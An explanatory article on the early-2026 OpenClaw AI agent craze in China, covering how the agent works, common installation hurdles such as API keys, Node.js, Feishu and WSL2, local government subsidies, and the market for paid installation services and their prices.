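# Paid OpenClaw installation and one-click packages in China, 2026

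## What OpenClaw is and how it became popular in China

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out actions on a computer, such as opening files or sending messages. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025. In early 2026 it spread in China from programmers to office workers, students and retirees, many of whom could not install it themselves. Some paid technicians to install it, and some of them later paid again to have it removed. In March 2026 Tencent, Zhipu, ByteDance, Baidu and other Chinese companies offered versions that they advertised as needing little or no setup.

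OpenClaw is an AI agent that relies on a separate AI model. The user has to pick one from an AI company, as Gordon (2026) explains in *‘Raise a lobster’*, an article for Fortune. OpenClaw adds instructions for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, connections to other software, and a memory of what the agent has already done. If someone asks OpenClaw to tidy a desktop, it moves the files itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot only gives advice.

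### One request, step by step

In an example from the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2026), a user asks OpenClaw to sort the PDF files on the desktop into folders by date. *一人公司超级助手* ("Super Assistant for the One-Person Company"), a handbook from Tsinghua University Press, describes in some detail the steps such a request goes through.

The user types the request into a chat app such as Feishu, ByteDance's office messenger. The request goes to the Gateway, the OpenClaw program that runs in the background and connects the model, the tools and the chat apps. According to the *Gateway architecture* page of OpenClaw's official documentation, each computer runs a single Gateway, which keeps all the chat connections open. By default, other programs can connect to it only from the same computer. The Gateway checks that the sender is allowed to give orders and identifies which conversation the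 message belongs to.

OpenClaw then sends the model the request, the recent messages, and any saved notes about the user's habits. If the model runs on a company's servers, OpenClaw also has to send an API key, a secret code that lets a program use the company's model. The company bills the key's owner by the token, a unit of text equal to a short word or a piece of a longer one.

The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a folder itself. Here, its text names a tool and an instruction to list the files on the desktop. OpenClaw runs the tool and sends the list back. The model then produces the next instruction, perhaps to create a folder for each month, followed by instructions to move the files into them one by one. If a step fails because a file has disappeared, OpenClaw sends the error back to the model, which produces a different instruction or a question for the user. The handbook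 describes this loop as thinking, acting, observing and reflecting. Once the files are in place, the model writes a short reply, the Gateway delivers it through the same chat, and OpenClaw saves whatever it may need next time.

Each turn of the loop uses tokens, including turns that go wrong, so one sentence from the user can trigger many paid calls to the model. These calls are hard to see from the chat window.

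The agent needs only basic tools to sort files, but users can add skills for more specialised work. A skill is a folder containing a plain-text file that tells the agent how to do a particular kind of task. ClawHub, the project's public catalogue, has thousands of skills according to the handbook and hundreds according to Xinmin Weekly.

The agent can also improvise when it has no skill for a job. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a writer sent it some voice memos to transcribe. It downloaded and installed transcription software without being told which program to use, then saved the transcripts in a document on his desktop. Xinmin Weekly regards this ability to write or fetch its own code as what makes the agent both impressive and dangerous. That seems right, because an agent allowed to install a transcription program can install other things too.

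OpenClaw can also start work without a new message. The magazine describes a manager whose agent ran every morning at eight. It summarised his news sources, listed the day's appointments, drafted replies to his email and sent everything to his phone.

### On the user's computer or on a company's

A local installation of OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and can access files there. A hosted version, which may be OpenClaw itself or a product based on it, runs on a company's servers. Guiyang Evening News' *全网刷屏的“龙虾”劝你不要盲目跟风* (2026), an article advising readers not to follow the trend blindly, compared the local kind to raising crayfish in one's own kitchen and the hosted kind to boarding them with a big company. The hosted agent works with one click and keeps running when the user's computer is off. But the user's data is stored on the company's servers, so the newspaper recommended the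 hosted kind for tasks that are not private.

The choice also affects what the agent can do. A hosted version can prepare a news briefing, but it cannot sort the PDFs on a user's desktop unless the user uploads them or links the two machines. Many of the uses people discussed in early 2026 were more like the briefing and did not require a local installation.

The local version of OpenClaw stores the agent's memory on the user's computer, in text files that the user can read and edit. According to the Tsinghua University Press handbook, it also passes the recent conversation and the user's saved preferences to the model. When that model is a DeepSeek or OpenAI model that runs in the cloud, this text leaves the computer. Both the handbook and the newspaper present the local version as keeping all data at home, but that is true only if the user also runs the model locally.

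### From WhatsApp Relay to OpenClaw

Steinberger began with a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. According to Scientific American, he wanted an agent that could look after his other agents. He soon named the assistant Clawd, and the software became known as Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic objected on trademark grounds. In late January 2026 Steinberger renamed the software Moltbot, because lobsters molt to grow. A few days later he changed the name to OpenClaw, writing in the announcement on the OpenClaw site that Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue".

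By then, two months after it started, the project had drawn two million visitors in one week and had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers publish and share code. On 2 March it had about 247,000 stars. A star is roughly a bookmark, and plenty of people who give one never run the software, so star counts are a better measure of attention among GitHub users than of working copies. In mid-February Steinberger joined OpenAI, and the project moved to an open-source foundation.

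### From programmers to the general public

The early users were mostly developers and hobbyists, in China as elsewhere. That changed in February, when Chinese social media filled with promises that ordinary people could create agents to handle their work and grow their businesses, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). After Steinberger's move to OpenAI, the big Chinese cloud companies rushed out their own versions.

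During these weeks, people began calling the software "little lobster", the Chinese word for crayfish, and described installing and using it as "raising a lobster". Sinica Podcast's *Raising the lobster* explains that the verb fits because the owner has to feed the agent tokens, train it with new skills and monitor its behaviour. Much of the advertising played down this upkeep.

The best-known lobster raiser was Fu Sheng, chief executive of the software company Cheetah Mobile, who broke his leg skiing over the Spring Festival holiday in February and took up OpenClaw in bed. Xinmin Weekly reports that 550,000 people watched a livestream in which he gave his agent tasks. The agent set up a daily news briefing for 9 a.m. and updated a website in two minutes. An earlier attempt at the update had taken a day and kept producing errors. The agent had traced those errors to a bug in OpenClaw's own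 code and reported the bug to the project. After the successful update, it opened WeChat on the computer and told Fu's contacts that the new site was up, and so many people visited that the site stopped loading.

Fu told his audience that anyone who can talk can raise a lobster. That describes using the agent once it works, but not setting it up. City News Service's *Latest Hot Tech Sensation Clamps Its Claws Into Public Fancy* (2026) notes that Fu had spent a lot of time on setup. He had written on social media about the many unexpected technical problems he ran into. His viewers saw a technology executive using the agent on a machine he had already tuned.

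A company in Xiamen shows how fast OpenClaw's audience widened. Huang Yanyan, who had left the property business to found an AI firm, told Strait Herald's *突然爆火的AI“龙虾* (2026) that her team first tried OpenClaw on 1 February and was teaching courses on it before the end of the month. On 5 March the team held a discussion evening, announced at short notice and only to its own contacts. It expected 30 people, but 200 came, including programmers and investors as well as business owners, students from out of town, and parents with their children. Huang compared the queues outside her company to those that used to form outside property sales offices.

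The next day, nearly 1,000 people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for free installation. By 9 March investors had joined in, and shares in the cloud companies UCloud and QingCloud rose by their 20 percent daily limit. Delegates discussed OpenClaw at the national political meetings in Beijing, where, according to the Strait Herald, the computer scientist Wang Jian predicted that it would soon become cheap and common. China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom* repeats a report that OpenClaw already had more users in China than in the United States. Users of free software that runs on private computers are hard to count, so the claim is best read as a sign of how large the craze looked at the time. Fu, however, estimated that 99 percent of the public still did not have OpenClaw.

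### Why people without technical training wanted it

The most obvious reason people wanted OpenClaw was for help with work and chores, a use they could understand without knowing what a language model is. Guiyang Evening News listed sorting files, answering email, ordering takeaway food and writing reports, and told readers that several hours' work could be cut to ten or twenty minutes. Xinmin Weekly suggested using it to check in for flights and to get scarce tickets for museums, concerts and trains, which a person might spend an hour refreshing a page for and still miss.

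In Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026), Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker in Beijing, said he hoped his agent would organise his specialised knowledge of the industry better than chatbots such as DeepSeek could. Reuters also found students and other retirees who wanted to turn what they knew into an app or a one-person company. Huanqiu's *多地宣布下场“养龙虾”* defines a one-person company as a business in which one person, working with AI, handles everything from development and production to operations and marketing.

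People were also afraid of being left behind. Thomas Luo, who founded a technology website, wrote half-jokingly on WeChat that if he said he had not opened his lobster lately, "it may mean I've been kicked out of the circle". City News Service describes office workers gossiping about their lobsters in the lift, though many had no idea how to use one. *China's OpenClaw craze*, a commentary from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics dated 1 April, says that for most individuals, raising lobsters was still mainly entertainment and experiment, along with a wish to take part in a new wave of technology.

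It is hard to say how much each motive mattered, since the evidence is mostly interviews and observations of crowds. The mix matters for what people went on to buy, because someone with a definite task could tell whether an installation was worth the money, while someone who mainly feared missing out could be satisfied just to see the lobster icon on the screen, at least for a few days.

### Subsidies in Longgang and Wuxi

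Local governments also encouraged the use of OpenClaw. On 9 March, Yicai Global's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* reported support policies from Longgang, the Shenzhen district where Huawei is based, and from the national high-tech district in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai. Both districts linked OpenClaw to one-person companies. National regulators were warning about the tool's security at the time (The Standard, *Chinas Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijings security concerns*).

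The Longgang District Government proposed ten measures in *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*. Developers could receive up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for contributing key code, publishing skills for the district's main industries or connecting the agent to robots and similar devices. Companies that buy or build OpenClaw systems could recover up to 40 percent of the project's cost, with a limit of 2 million yuan per company per year. The measures would also provide a 30 percent subsidy for "lobster boxes", storage devices that come with the agent ready to use.

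Other reported figures do not all agree. Gordon reports grants of up to 10 million yuan for one-person companies in Longgang, and up to 5 million in Wuxi for breakthroughs in robotics and industry. The Shanghai University of Finance and Economics commentary describes Wuxi's 5 million as a subsidy for computing power and puts Longgang's computing subsidy at 4 million.

Nearly all of this money was for companies and developers. The measure most useful to a retiree with a laptop was the first on Longgang's list, which would encourage "lobster service zones" where people could get OpenClaw installed for free, and would subsidize some of the operators. But the list was still a draft on 9 March, when the district was asking the public for comments, according to City News Service's *Shenzhen District Proposes Policy to Boost OpenClaw and OPC Development* (2026).

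## How OpenClaw was installed in early 2026, and where users got stuck

Free installation was worth queuing for because the standard method required typing commands. OpenClaw's *Getting Started* (2026), the documentation page for first-time users, had the same text from 11 February into March. It lists one prerequisite, the program Node.js, and then four commands, which install OpenClaw, start a setup wizard, check that the Gateway is running, and open a chat page in the browser. OpenClaw's *FAQ* allows two to five minutes for the installation and another five to fifteen for the wizard.

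Those times are believable for a programmer who has the right tools and an account with an AI company. Other people had to work out the steps missing between the four commands, and the biggest was getting an API key. The February page did not list a key among the things to have ready, although most users could not get any answers without one. OpenClaw later added it to the list.

### The terminal and Node.js

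The commands go into a terminal, a window where the user types instructions instead of clicking. Macs come with one called Terminal, and Windows has PowerShell. The two need different installation commands, so a beginner who copied the Mac line into PowerShell got an error immediately. The output can also be hard to interpret, because a command that works may print nothing and one that fails may print a screenful of text in which only one line matters.

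The title of a guide dated 14 February on a Shanghai University of Finance and Economics website promises deployment in ten minutes. The author then jokes that OpenClaw looks complicated and in fact is not simple at all. The author warns that installation is done entirely on the command line and that readers should know some basic Linux commands. The author had not tried it on Windows.

Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. OpenClaw needs version 22 or later, so a copy installed years earlier for another purpose could be too old. Typing `node --version` shows which version is installed. OpenClaw's *Node.js* page lists two main ways to get a newer one. The user can type a command for a package manager, a program that installs other programs (Homebrew on a Mac, winget on Windows), or download an ordinary installer from the Node.js website. The installer is easier for a beginner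 because it needs only clicks.

### The install script and its errors

In principle users could skip that step, because the recommended command downloads and runs a script from OpenClaw's website that looks for Node automatically. OpenClaw's *Installer internals* describes the steps. On a Mac, the script installs Homebrew if it is missing and uses it to install Node. It adds Git, a tool for fetching and tracking code, and then downloads OpenClaw from npm, the public catalogue of JavaScript packages. On Windows, the script tries three package managers in turn to get Node. Once OpenClaw is installed, the script normally starts the wizard.

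The documentation covers several errors that a user might see in the terminal:

| What the user saw | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| "spawn git ENOENT" on Windows | Git is missing, and npm needs it to fetch some components | Install Git for Windows, reopen PowerShell and run the script again |
| "openclaw is not recognized" on Windows, or "command not found" elsewhere | The terminal does not look in the folder where npm put OpenClaw | Add that folder to the PATH setting and open a new terminal |
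| "EACCES" on Linux | npm is trying to write to a folder that the user may not change | Point npm to a folder in the user's home directory |
| Chinese characters appear as gibberish on Windows | The terminal is using the wrong text encoding | Switch PowerShell to UTF-8 and restart the Gateway |

PATH is the list of folders that a terminal searches for programs. A user with the second error had a complete copy of OpenClaw on the disk but could not start it. The February edition of OpenClaw's installer page told Windows users to add `\bin` to the end of the folder's name, which is correct on a Mac but not on Windows. The FAQ contained the same mistake, while the Node.js page had the right instruction. Users who followed the wrong instruction exactly got the same error again, with no hint that the instruction was at fault. The developers corrected the installer page and the FAQ on 2 March.

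Sometimes the script seemed to hang. On macOS or Linux, users could run it again with an option that prints each step. The Windows script had no such option, so the documentation gave three lines of PowerShell to trace it.

### The wizard, the model and the API key

The wizard is a series of questions in the terminal. OpenClaw's *CLI Onboarding Reference* lists the steps in order: the model and its key, a folder for the agent's files, the Gateway's settings, chat apps, the background service, a health check and skills. A quick-start mode fills in the folder and the Gateway settings. Users could rerun the wizard without losing anything unless they chose to reset, so most wrong answers were easy to fix.

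The wizard could not provide a model, so the user needed a key to use one from an AI company. Even users who had the company's chatbot on their phones had to open an account on its site for developers, usually pay some money in, create the key and paste it into the terminal.

The wizard's first option, marked as recommended, was an Anthropic API key. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in mainland China, so a user there who followed the recommendation needed a way around the restriction, and often a foreign phone number and bank card. Picking a Chinese model made more sense. The wizard could write the settings for MiniMax and for Kimi, the model family from Beijing-based Moonshot, and it also offered Zhipu's GLM. For any other provider, the user had to enter the service address, exact model name and key, and choose between two technical formats.

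The Shanghai guide suggested DeepSeek, Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen or ByteDance's cloud service, and told readers to get the key before they started. It also said that new Zhipu accounts came with 20 million free tokens. A beginner could use these to check that the installation worked before paying for anything.

A user known as Ami chose an expensive model, did not buy any credit for it and got no reply from the agent.

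Every earlier step can succeed even if the user's key belongs to an empty account. The wizard checks that the model exists and that it has some form of login, but the documentation mentions no check of the account's balance. The Gateway then starts and the chat page opens, which according to the beginners' page means that the Gateway is "ready for use". It is ready, but it only passes messages along, and the AI company refuses the user's first greeting because the account has no money in it.

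The FAQ covers a similar symptom, in which the opening line "Wake up, my friend!" gets no answer and the token count stays at zero because the agent never ran. It says to restart the Gateway, check the model's login and read the log. Restarting doesn't help if the account is empty. The company's refusal is most likely to appear in the log, but the user has to know to type `openclaw logs --follow` and then spot the right line. OpenClaw's March troubleshooting advice for agents that do not answer starts with message routing and permissions, which would have misled Ami.

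Anyone who knew the cause could easily fix the problem by buying credit or switching to a cheaper model. Later versions of OpenClaw require a real reply from the model before setup continues, which would have caught the problem at the step where it arose.

### Keeping the Gateway running

The wizard can also register the Gateway as a background service, or "daemon", so that it starts automatically and keeps running after the user closes the terminal. The full command, `openclaw onboard --install-daemon`, includes this step. OpenClaw sets up the service as a LaunchAgent on a Mac, a systemd service on Linux or a Scheduled Task on Windows.

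A user who skipped this step might not notice at first, because the agent still answered while the terminal was open and only stopped responding later. `openclaw gateway status` shows whether the service is running, and `openclaw gateway install` adds it if it is missing. On a Mac, the user also has to be logged in for the service to run. These fixes are simple, but the user has to know that OpenClaw has a separate background program, which is easy to miss when only a chat window is visible.

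### Connecting Feishu

The chat page in the browser needs no further setup. But many people wanted to give orders from their phones, which required connecting a chat app. The simplest to connect were foreign. WhatsApp requires the user to scan a QR code, and Telegram requires one code from the app. China blocks both, along with Signal and Discord. Feishu was the only Chinese app among the seven chat apps that OpenClaw's *Pairing* (2026) page listed in late February.

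Connecting Feishu took much more work. OpenClaw's *Feishu bot* (2026) page, in its version of 6 February, has the user do the following:

1. Install the Feishu plugin from the terminal.
2. Sign in to Feishu's site for software developers and create an "enterprise app" with a name, a description and an icon.
3. Copy the app's ID and its secret, which works as a password.
4. Paste in a block of code that requests 16 permissions for the app and three for the user.
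5. Turn on the bot function and name the bot.
6. Enter the ID and secret in OpenClaw and start the Gateway.
7. Return to Feishu's site, choose "long connection" and add the event for incoming messages.
8. Create a version of the app, submit it for review and wait for an administrator to approve it.

A retiree who wanted an assistant on their phone had to register an enterprise app and publish it. Approval is usually automatic, according to the page, but an employee using a company's Feishu account still depended on that company's administrator.

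The seventh step caused the most trouble. In a long connection, the user's computer connects to Feishu and stays connected, so messages can arrive even if the computer has no public internet address. If the Gateway is not running when the user chooses this setting, Feishu's website may refuse to save it, even though the cause is on the user's computer. According to yeasy's OpenClaw guide, a Chinese handbook on GitBook, many beginners fail here. The guide's remedy is to work in Feishu first, then in OpenClaw, then in Feishu again.

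The Shanghai guide reverses this order by having readers set up everything in Feishu, including the event subscription and the published version, before they install OpenClaw. Anyone who followed it exactly risked the failure that the official page warns about. The guide also lists 23 app permissions instead of 16, and the extra ones include reading documents and working with spreadsheets. A beginner pasting in either block of code had no practical way to judge whether the agent needed all of those permissions.

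The official page listed six things to check if the bot was connected but did not reply: whether Feishu had approved the app, whether the event and the long connection were on, whether the permissions were complete, whether the Gateway was running, and what the log contained. Later versions of OpenClaw can create the bot through a QR code.

### Approval and the first test

Even a correctly connected bot did not act on its owner's messages at first. By default, OpenClaw sends each new sender an eight-character code and ignores the message until someone approves that code on the computer, according to OpenClaw's page on pairing. For Feishu, the command is `openclaw pairing approve feishu`, followed by the code. The code expires after an hour.

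This protects the owner, since a stranger who finds the bot cannot use it. Beginners could mistake it for a fault, because the bot answered the first message with a string of letters and numbers and then did nothing. Someone trying the bot while out also had to wait until they were back at the computer. A phone or second computer that connects directly to the Gateway needs a separate approval. `openclaw devices list` shows the request, and `openclaw devices approve` accepts it.

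The browser page has its own password, which OpenClaw's documentation calls a token, but it is unrelated to the tokens that AI companies bill for. In February the wizard opened the page through a link that contained this password. A user with the wrong password saw the word "unauthorized" or a page that kept trying to reconnect, and could fix this by copying the right password from OpenClaw's settings.

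OpenClaw's *Install* page gives three commands for checking the installation. `openclaw doctor` checks the settings for faults, `openclaw status` reports on the Gateway, and `openclaw dashboard` opens the chat page. The best test for a beginner was simpler: send a message and wait for a sensible answer. This tests the model, the key and the credit together, but the four commands on the beginners' page ended just before this step.

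### Why Windows was harder

The *Install* page strongly recommended that Windows users run OpenClaw under WSL2, a Microsoft feature that runs a Linux system inside Windows. OpenClaw's *Windows (WSL2)* page explains that the tools and skills OpenClaw relies on work more reliably on Linux, and that installing directly on Windows "might be trickier". Another copy of the page calls direct installation "untested and more problematic".

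On Windows, the recommended route required installing a second operating system, Linux, before OpenClaw. The user opened PowerShell as an administrator, typed `wsl --install` and restarted the computer if Windows asked. This added a Linux terminal with its own username and password, and the user had to know whether to enter each command there or in PowerShell.

The next step was to turn on systemd, the part of Linux that runs background services, which is off in some WSL2 installations. CoClaw's *Windows (WSL2)*, a third-party troubleshooting page, reports that without systemd, OpenClaw installs normally but registering the Gateway as a service fails. To fix this, the user adds two lines to a Linux settings file, shuts Linux down from PowerShell, reopens it and checks that systemd is running.

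The next step was installing OpenClaw itself, which the February page made harder than necessary. It told readers to follow the normal Linux instructions, but the commands it listed build OpenClaw from source code, a method the *Install* page describes as meant for contributors and people who want to run their own copy of the code. Those commands fetch the code from GitHub and require pnpm, a tool the normal method doesn't need. They also omit the step that makes the `openclaw` command available everywhere, so the last command, `openclaw onboard`, was likely to fail with "command not found". Readers who clicked through to the beginners' page and used its one-line Linux command avoided these problems.

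WSL2 also has its own network. To reach the Gateway from another machine, the user had to forward traffic from Windows to Linux, and the Linux address could change after a restart. Feishu users avoided this problem because the long connection starts from inside WSL2. The agent's files were also in Linux, and the agent could reach the Windows desktop only through a special folder. To have it sort PDFs on the desktop, the user had to know where that folder was or rely on the agent to find it.

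A Windows user could ignore the recommendation and run the much shorter PowerShell script, but was then more likely to encounter the missing Git, the PATH error and the garbled Chinese text. The script was probably still the better choice for a beginner who only wanted to try the agent in a browser.

### Downloads in China and Xiaojun's Mac

The standard installation uses several foreign sites. OpenClaw comes from npm, its source code is on GitHub, and Homebrew also downloads from GitHub. Connections to GitHub from mainland China are often slow or drop, though China does not block the site completely. The installation can then stall or stop with a network error that includes no instructions a beginner could follow.

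The usual remedy for slow npm downloads is a mirror, a copy of the npm catalogue on a server in China. The Shanghai guide gives a single npm command that installs OpenClaw using such a mirror. This speeds up the download, but it skips the install script, so users have to install Node and Git themselves. The mirror also covers only npm packages, so any component that npm fetches through Git may still come from a foreign site.

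A technician known as Xiaojun ran into the Mac side of this. The customer's computer had no Homebrew and no configured API key.

The install script adds the missing Homebrew automatically, but this is one of the heavier steps on a new Mac. Homebrew requires an administrator's password, may first download Apple's developer tools, and then downloads its own files from GitHub. If that download fails, the script cannot go on to install Node. A technician can bypass Homebrew by installing Node from its website and OpenClaw from a Chinese mirror. Homebrew may still be needed later, because the wizard's last stage uses it to install extra software for some skills.

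A technician could finish every technical step and still leave the customer with a copy of OpenClaw that did not work, because the agent also needs a key from an account with an AI company. That account should belong to the customer, who has to register it and pay. If a technician enters their own key instead, they pay for everything the customer does with the agent, and it stops working when they cancel the key.

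### Whether a chatbot made it easy

Arguably, none of this was very hard in 2026, because anyone could ask a chatbot. Most of the errors in the table above have distinctive names, so a user who pasted "spawn git ENOENT" into DeepSeek could expect a correct explanation and the steps to fix it. The command `openclaw status --all` also prints a report on OpenClaw's state, with passwords removed, which gives a chatbot plenty of detail for diagnosing a problem. A patient person with a Mac and a free evening could probably have installed OpenClaw this way.

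In their February FAQ, OpenClaw's developers advised users who were stuck to use an AI agent that could see their machine, and named Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They explained that most such problems lie in the settings of the user's own computer, which remote helpers cannot inspect. A chatbot in a browser has the same limitation, since it knows only what the user tells it. But Anthropic and OpenAI do not serve mainland China, and a beginner would have had to install one of their agents first.

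In those weeks, chatbots without web search also had little information about OpenClaw or gave commands under an old name, because the software was new and had recently been renamed. Chatbots with web search could find the official pages, which gave wrong PATH advice until March.

If Ami had told a chatbot only that the agent did not reply, it would have had many possible causes to go through, such as a stopped Gateway, an unapproved sender or an unpublished Feishu app. A good chatbot would have got to the account balance after some questions, perhaps quite soon if Ami had mentioned the model. That would have helped, but only if the user stayed with a conversation about software they did not understand. A chatbot could have explained to Xiaojun's customer how to get a key, but the customer would still have had to open the account and pay.

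Nikkei Asia reported in March that Wang, a 35-year-old content director at one of China's biggest technology companies, got OpenClaw running on his desktop after hurdles that included registration, payment and setting up the Gateway. It wrote that nearly all Chinese users faced such challenges. That is a broad claim to base on one interview, but it fits the documentation, and two of the three hurdles it named involved accounts and money. A chatbot could guide someone like Wang through the Gateway setup, but it was less useful to people who did not want to open a terminal at all, including many of those who paid for installation.

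## Hiring a technician: prices, sellers and what the buyer got

People who did not want to use a terminal could pay someone to install OpenClaw for them. They found installers mainly on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, and on Xiaohongshu, a social media app where people also advertise services. In *OpenClaw has become popular* (2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Blue Whale News, Hao found that by 5 March installation had a going rate and several online shops showed more than 1,000 sales.

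### From listing to handover

A buyer searched for "lobster installation", messaged a seller and chose between a remote session and a home visit. For a remote session, the buyer installed a remote-control program and gave the technician a code, which let the technician use the buyer's mouse and keyboard from another city. While the buyer watched, the technician installed and set up OpenClaw, sent the agent a test message and disconnected once it answered.

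A home visit included the same work plus a lesson. Sellers told Hao that installing OpenClaw, getting the model working and teaching the customer to use it took more than two hours in all. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the installation and the wizard take 20 minutes at most, so sellers probably spent much of the visit on accounts, errors and teaching. Some visits were harder, like Xiaojun's to the customer with no Homebrew and no API key.

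Whether the technician came in person or worked remotely, the buyer still had to supply passwords and login codes and pay an AI company. A technician in the room could point at the screen and look away while the customer typed. A remote technician had to ask for each item by chat or phone, and a buyer in a hurry might send the passwords.

Remote sessions also resembled a common fraud in which a caller persuades the victim to share a screen or hand over control of a device. Guiyang Evening News (2026) mentions a buyer who was alarmed to get a call from an anti-fraud centre five minutes after a remote installation. This resemblance is the most likely reason for the call, and the call does not mean the seller had done anything wrong.

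Tencent Cloud's marketing page *OpenClaw is a hit; on-site installation, priced at 500 yuan per session* lists as one advantage of a visit that clients have seen the agent running and so know that it works. But a reply to "hello" only proves that the Gateway, the model and the key work, and is little evidence that the agent can do the job the customer had in mind.

KrASIA's *What is OpenClaw*, an English version of a report by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, describes two cases. In the first, a customer paid 800 yuan for a home installation that was supposed to include common skills. The skills were on the computer, but the installer had not entered the customer's API key or the other logins needed, so the skills were unusable. In the second, a customer complained less than two hours after a visit from A-Cong, a technology entrepreneur in Hangzhou who installs OpenClaw for clients. The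 customer said the agent was "stupid" and could not manage a simple search.

KrASIA attributes the second complaint to beginners expecting the software to handle complex tasks straight away. That may be right, but a missing login can look the same to the customer, because web search often needs a separate key from the model's. A customer who asked to see each skill complete one real task before the technician left would have caught both problems.

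### What installation cost

City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China, Sparks US$36,000 Installation Boom* (2026) came out on the same day as Hao's article and gives the same usual price for a visit but a much higher price for remote work. The table lists the prices news outlets reported in March 2026.

| What the buyer paid for | Price in yuan | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Remote installation | 50–100 | Hao, 5 March; Xinmin Weekly, 23 March |
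| Remote installation, advertised with round-the-clock support | About 300 | City News Service, 5 March |
| Home visit | 300–800, most often 500 | Hao, 5 March; Xinmin Weekly, 23 March |
| Home visit in Beijing with Feishu, GitHub and a month of tokens | 499 | City News Service, 5 March |
| Home visit with "common skills" that did not work | 800 | KrASIA, late March |
| Session with tutorials and troubleshooting | Up to 1,000 | City News Service, 5 March |
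| Setting up one skill | Up to 2,000 | KrASIA, late March |
| Installation for five or six employees, connected to Feishu | More than 10,000 | KrASIA, late March |

Xinmin Weekly gives the same price ranges as Hao in almost the same words, so it probably took them from her article or the same source. Its later date is therefore poor evidence that prices held steady through March. The 500-yuan visit is better supported, since City News Service and KrASIA also report it.

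Other offers fell outside these ranges. The cheapest remote installations cost about 30 yuan, many cost between 100 and 200, and some sellers quoted 5,000 or 16,000 yuan. Remote installations are cheaper than in-person ones because a technician at home can do several in an afternoon, starting the next while the last computer is still downloading. A visit takes two hours plus the journey.

Skills raised the price most. A customer who ordered a basic visit and two skills at the top rate KrASIA reports would have paid 4,500 yuan, so a quote of 5,000 was in line with the rest of the market. Since ClawHub's skills are free to download, the customer was paying for someone to choose the right one, connect it to the accounts it needed and adjust it until it did the job. This could take real work. Fu Sheng, the chief executive of Cheetah Mobile, spent two days on trial and error before his agent could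 read his contacts, and then turned the solution into a skill. But customers couldn't easily tell whether a technician had spent days adjusting a skill or had only downloaded it.

Connecting OpenClaw to a chat app also raised the price, especially for a company that wanted Feishu connected for several people. One company paid more than 10,000 yuan for five or six employees, or roughly 1,700 to 2,000 yuan each, about four times the price of an ordinary home visit. Less than half a month later, according to KrASIA, Feishu was offering OpenClaw "digital employees" in a livestream for 9.9 yuan.

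Some sellers included tokens, so a beginner could use the agent at once without opening an account. The Beijing visit with a month of tokens cost 499 yuan, about the same as an ordinary visit without them, so either the installer was working for less than the usual rate or the allowance was small. If the tokens came from the installer's account, the buyer would have to open one, or pay the installer again, when the month ended.

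At the expensive end, sellers offered Macs with OpenClaw already installed. Most of the price was for the computer, so these packages are hard to compare with a home visit. For someone already planning to buy a second computer, the advantage was that the agent could run day and night on a machine without the owner's private files. KrASIA gave similar advice, suggesting that people try OpenClaw on a spare computer. The buyer still needed a model account and, unlike a customer at a home visit, couldn't watch what the seller put on the machine.

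As more sellers entered the market, they also competed on extras that cost them little. Hao found offers of free help at any hour and promises to teach customers until they had learned. One seller also offered to cook the customer a home-style meal.

### Digital Life Kha'Zix buys a visit

Digital Life Kha'Zix, a blogger who writes about AI, tested the trade as a customer, received seven replies from sellers and bought a home visit for 499 yuan. The installer had no technical background and rarely used OpenClaw himself.

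City News Service almost certainly describes the same visit, although it identifies the buyer only as a user in Beijing. It gives the same price and says the installer was a former internet operations worker without technical training. He set up OpenClaw, linked it to Feishu and GitHub, and included a month of token use. He had started offering the service after seeing other people's posts about it, and was getting several orders a day. He said most of his clients worked in film, media, finance or technology and hoped to work more efficiently.

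The buyer got what the seller had promised. Installing OpenClaw mostly means following a fixed series of steps and recognising a few recurring errors. Someone who has done it thirty times, even without understanding what Node.js does, will be faster than a good programmer doing it for the first time. The installer also handled the awkward step of connecting OpenClaw to Feishu.

His lack of experience as a user mattered more. If a visit costs 500 yuan instead of 100 because it includes teaching, the customer is paying mainly for advice on what to use the agent for, which model to choose and when to stop it. A person who rarely uses OpenClaw can offer little of that advice. The GitHub link also suggests this. It is useful to programmers, but few people who need help with a terminal keep code on GitHub, so it was probably part of a standard package.

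This was one purchase in one city, and the customer knew enough to ask the installer about his background. An office worker would have watched the installer type commands confidently and seen a chat window open, and would have had no particular reason to ask.

### Programmers, brokers and resellers

Programmers did most of the home visits, according to Hao. One of them, who posts on Xiaohongshu as "Xika Wants Freedom", had written about installing OpenClaw on her company's internal network. So many colleagues asked her about it that she advertised on social media, and the first enquiries came the same evening. More than 30 people contacted her on her busiest day, but she found home visits physically tiring and turned some down.

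A-Cong told 36Kr that three clients hired him within two days. They worked in e-commerce, online media and stock trading, and none had a technical background.

Brokers connected people like these with customers. Hao found that some former computer repair and network maintenance businesses were recruiting installers on social media. They put the recruits in chat groups and sent them orders from across the country, including Beijing, Shanghai, Suzhou, Wuhan, Xi'an and Chengdu. Their advertisements asked for some skill at explaining things. A broker could find a technician in a city where the customer knew nobody. But the customer chose a listing without knowing who would come, and if OpenClaw stopped working a week later, the broker and the installer could each refer the customer to the other.

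Feng Qingyang, a Beijing programmer, turned a side job installing OpenClaw into a business with more than 100 staff, according to MIT Technology Review. The business had handled about 7,000 orders at an average of about 248 yuan each. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* repeats the figures without naming him and says the growth took weeks.

Feng's sales came to about 1.7 million yuan over a few weeks, or around 17,000 yuan for each of his 100 workers. If he paid them 8,000 yuan each for a single month, wages would have totaled 800,000 yuan, before any advertising, marketplace fees or refunds. He may still have made a good profit, but the business needed a steady supply of new customers because most people install OpenClaw only once. Most of the orders were probably remote, since the average price of 248 yuan was about half that of a home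 visit.

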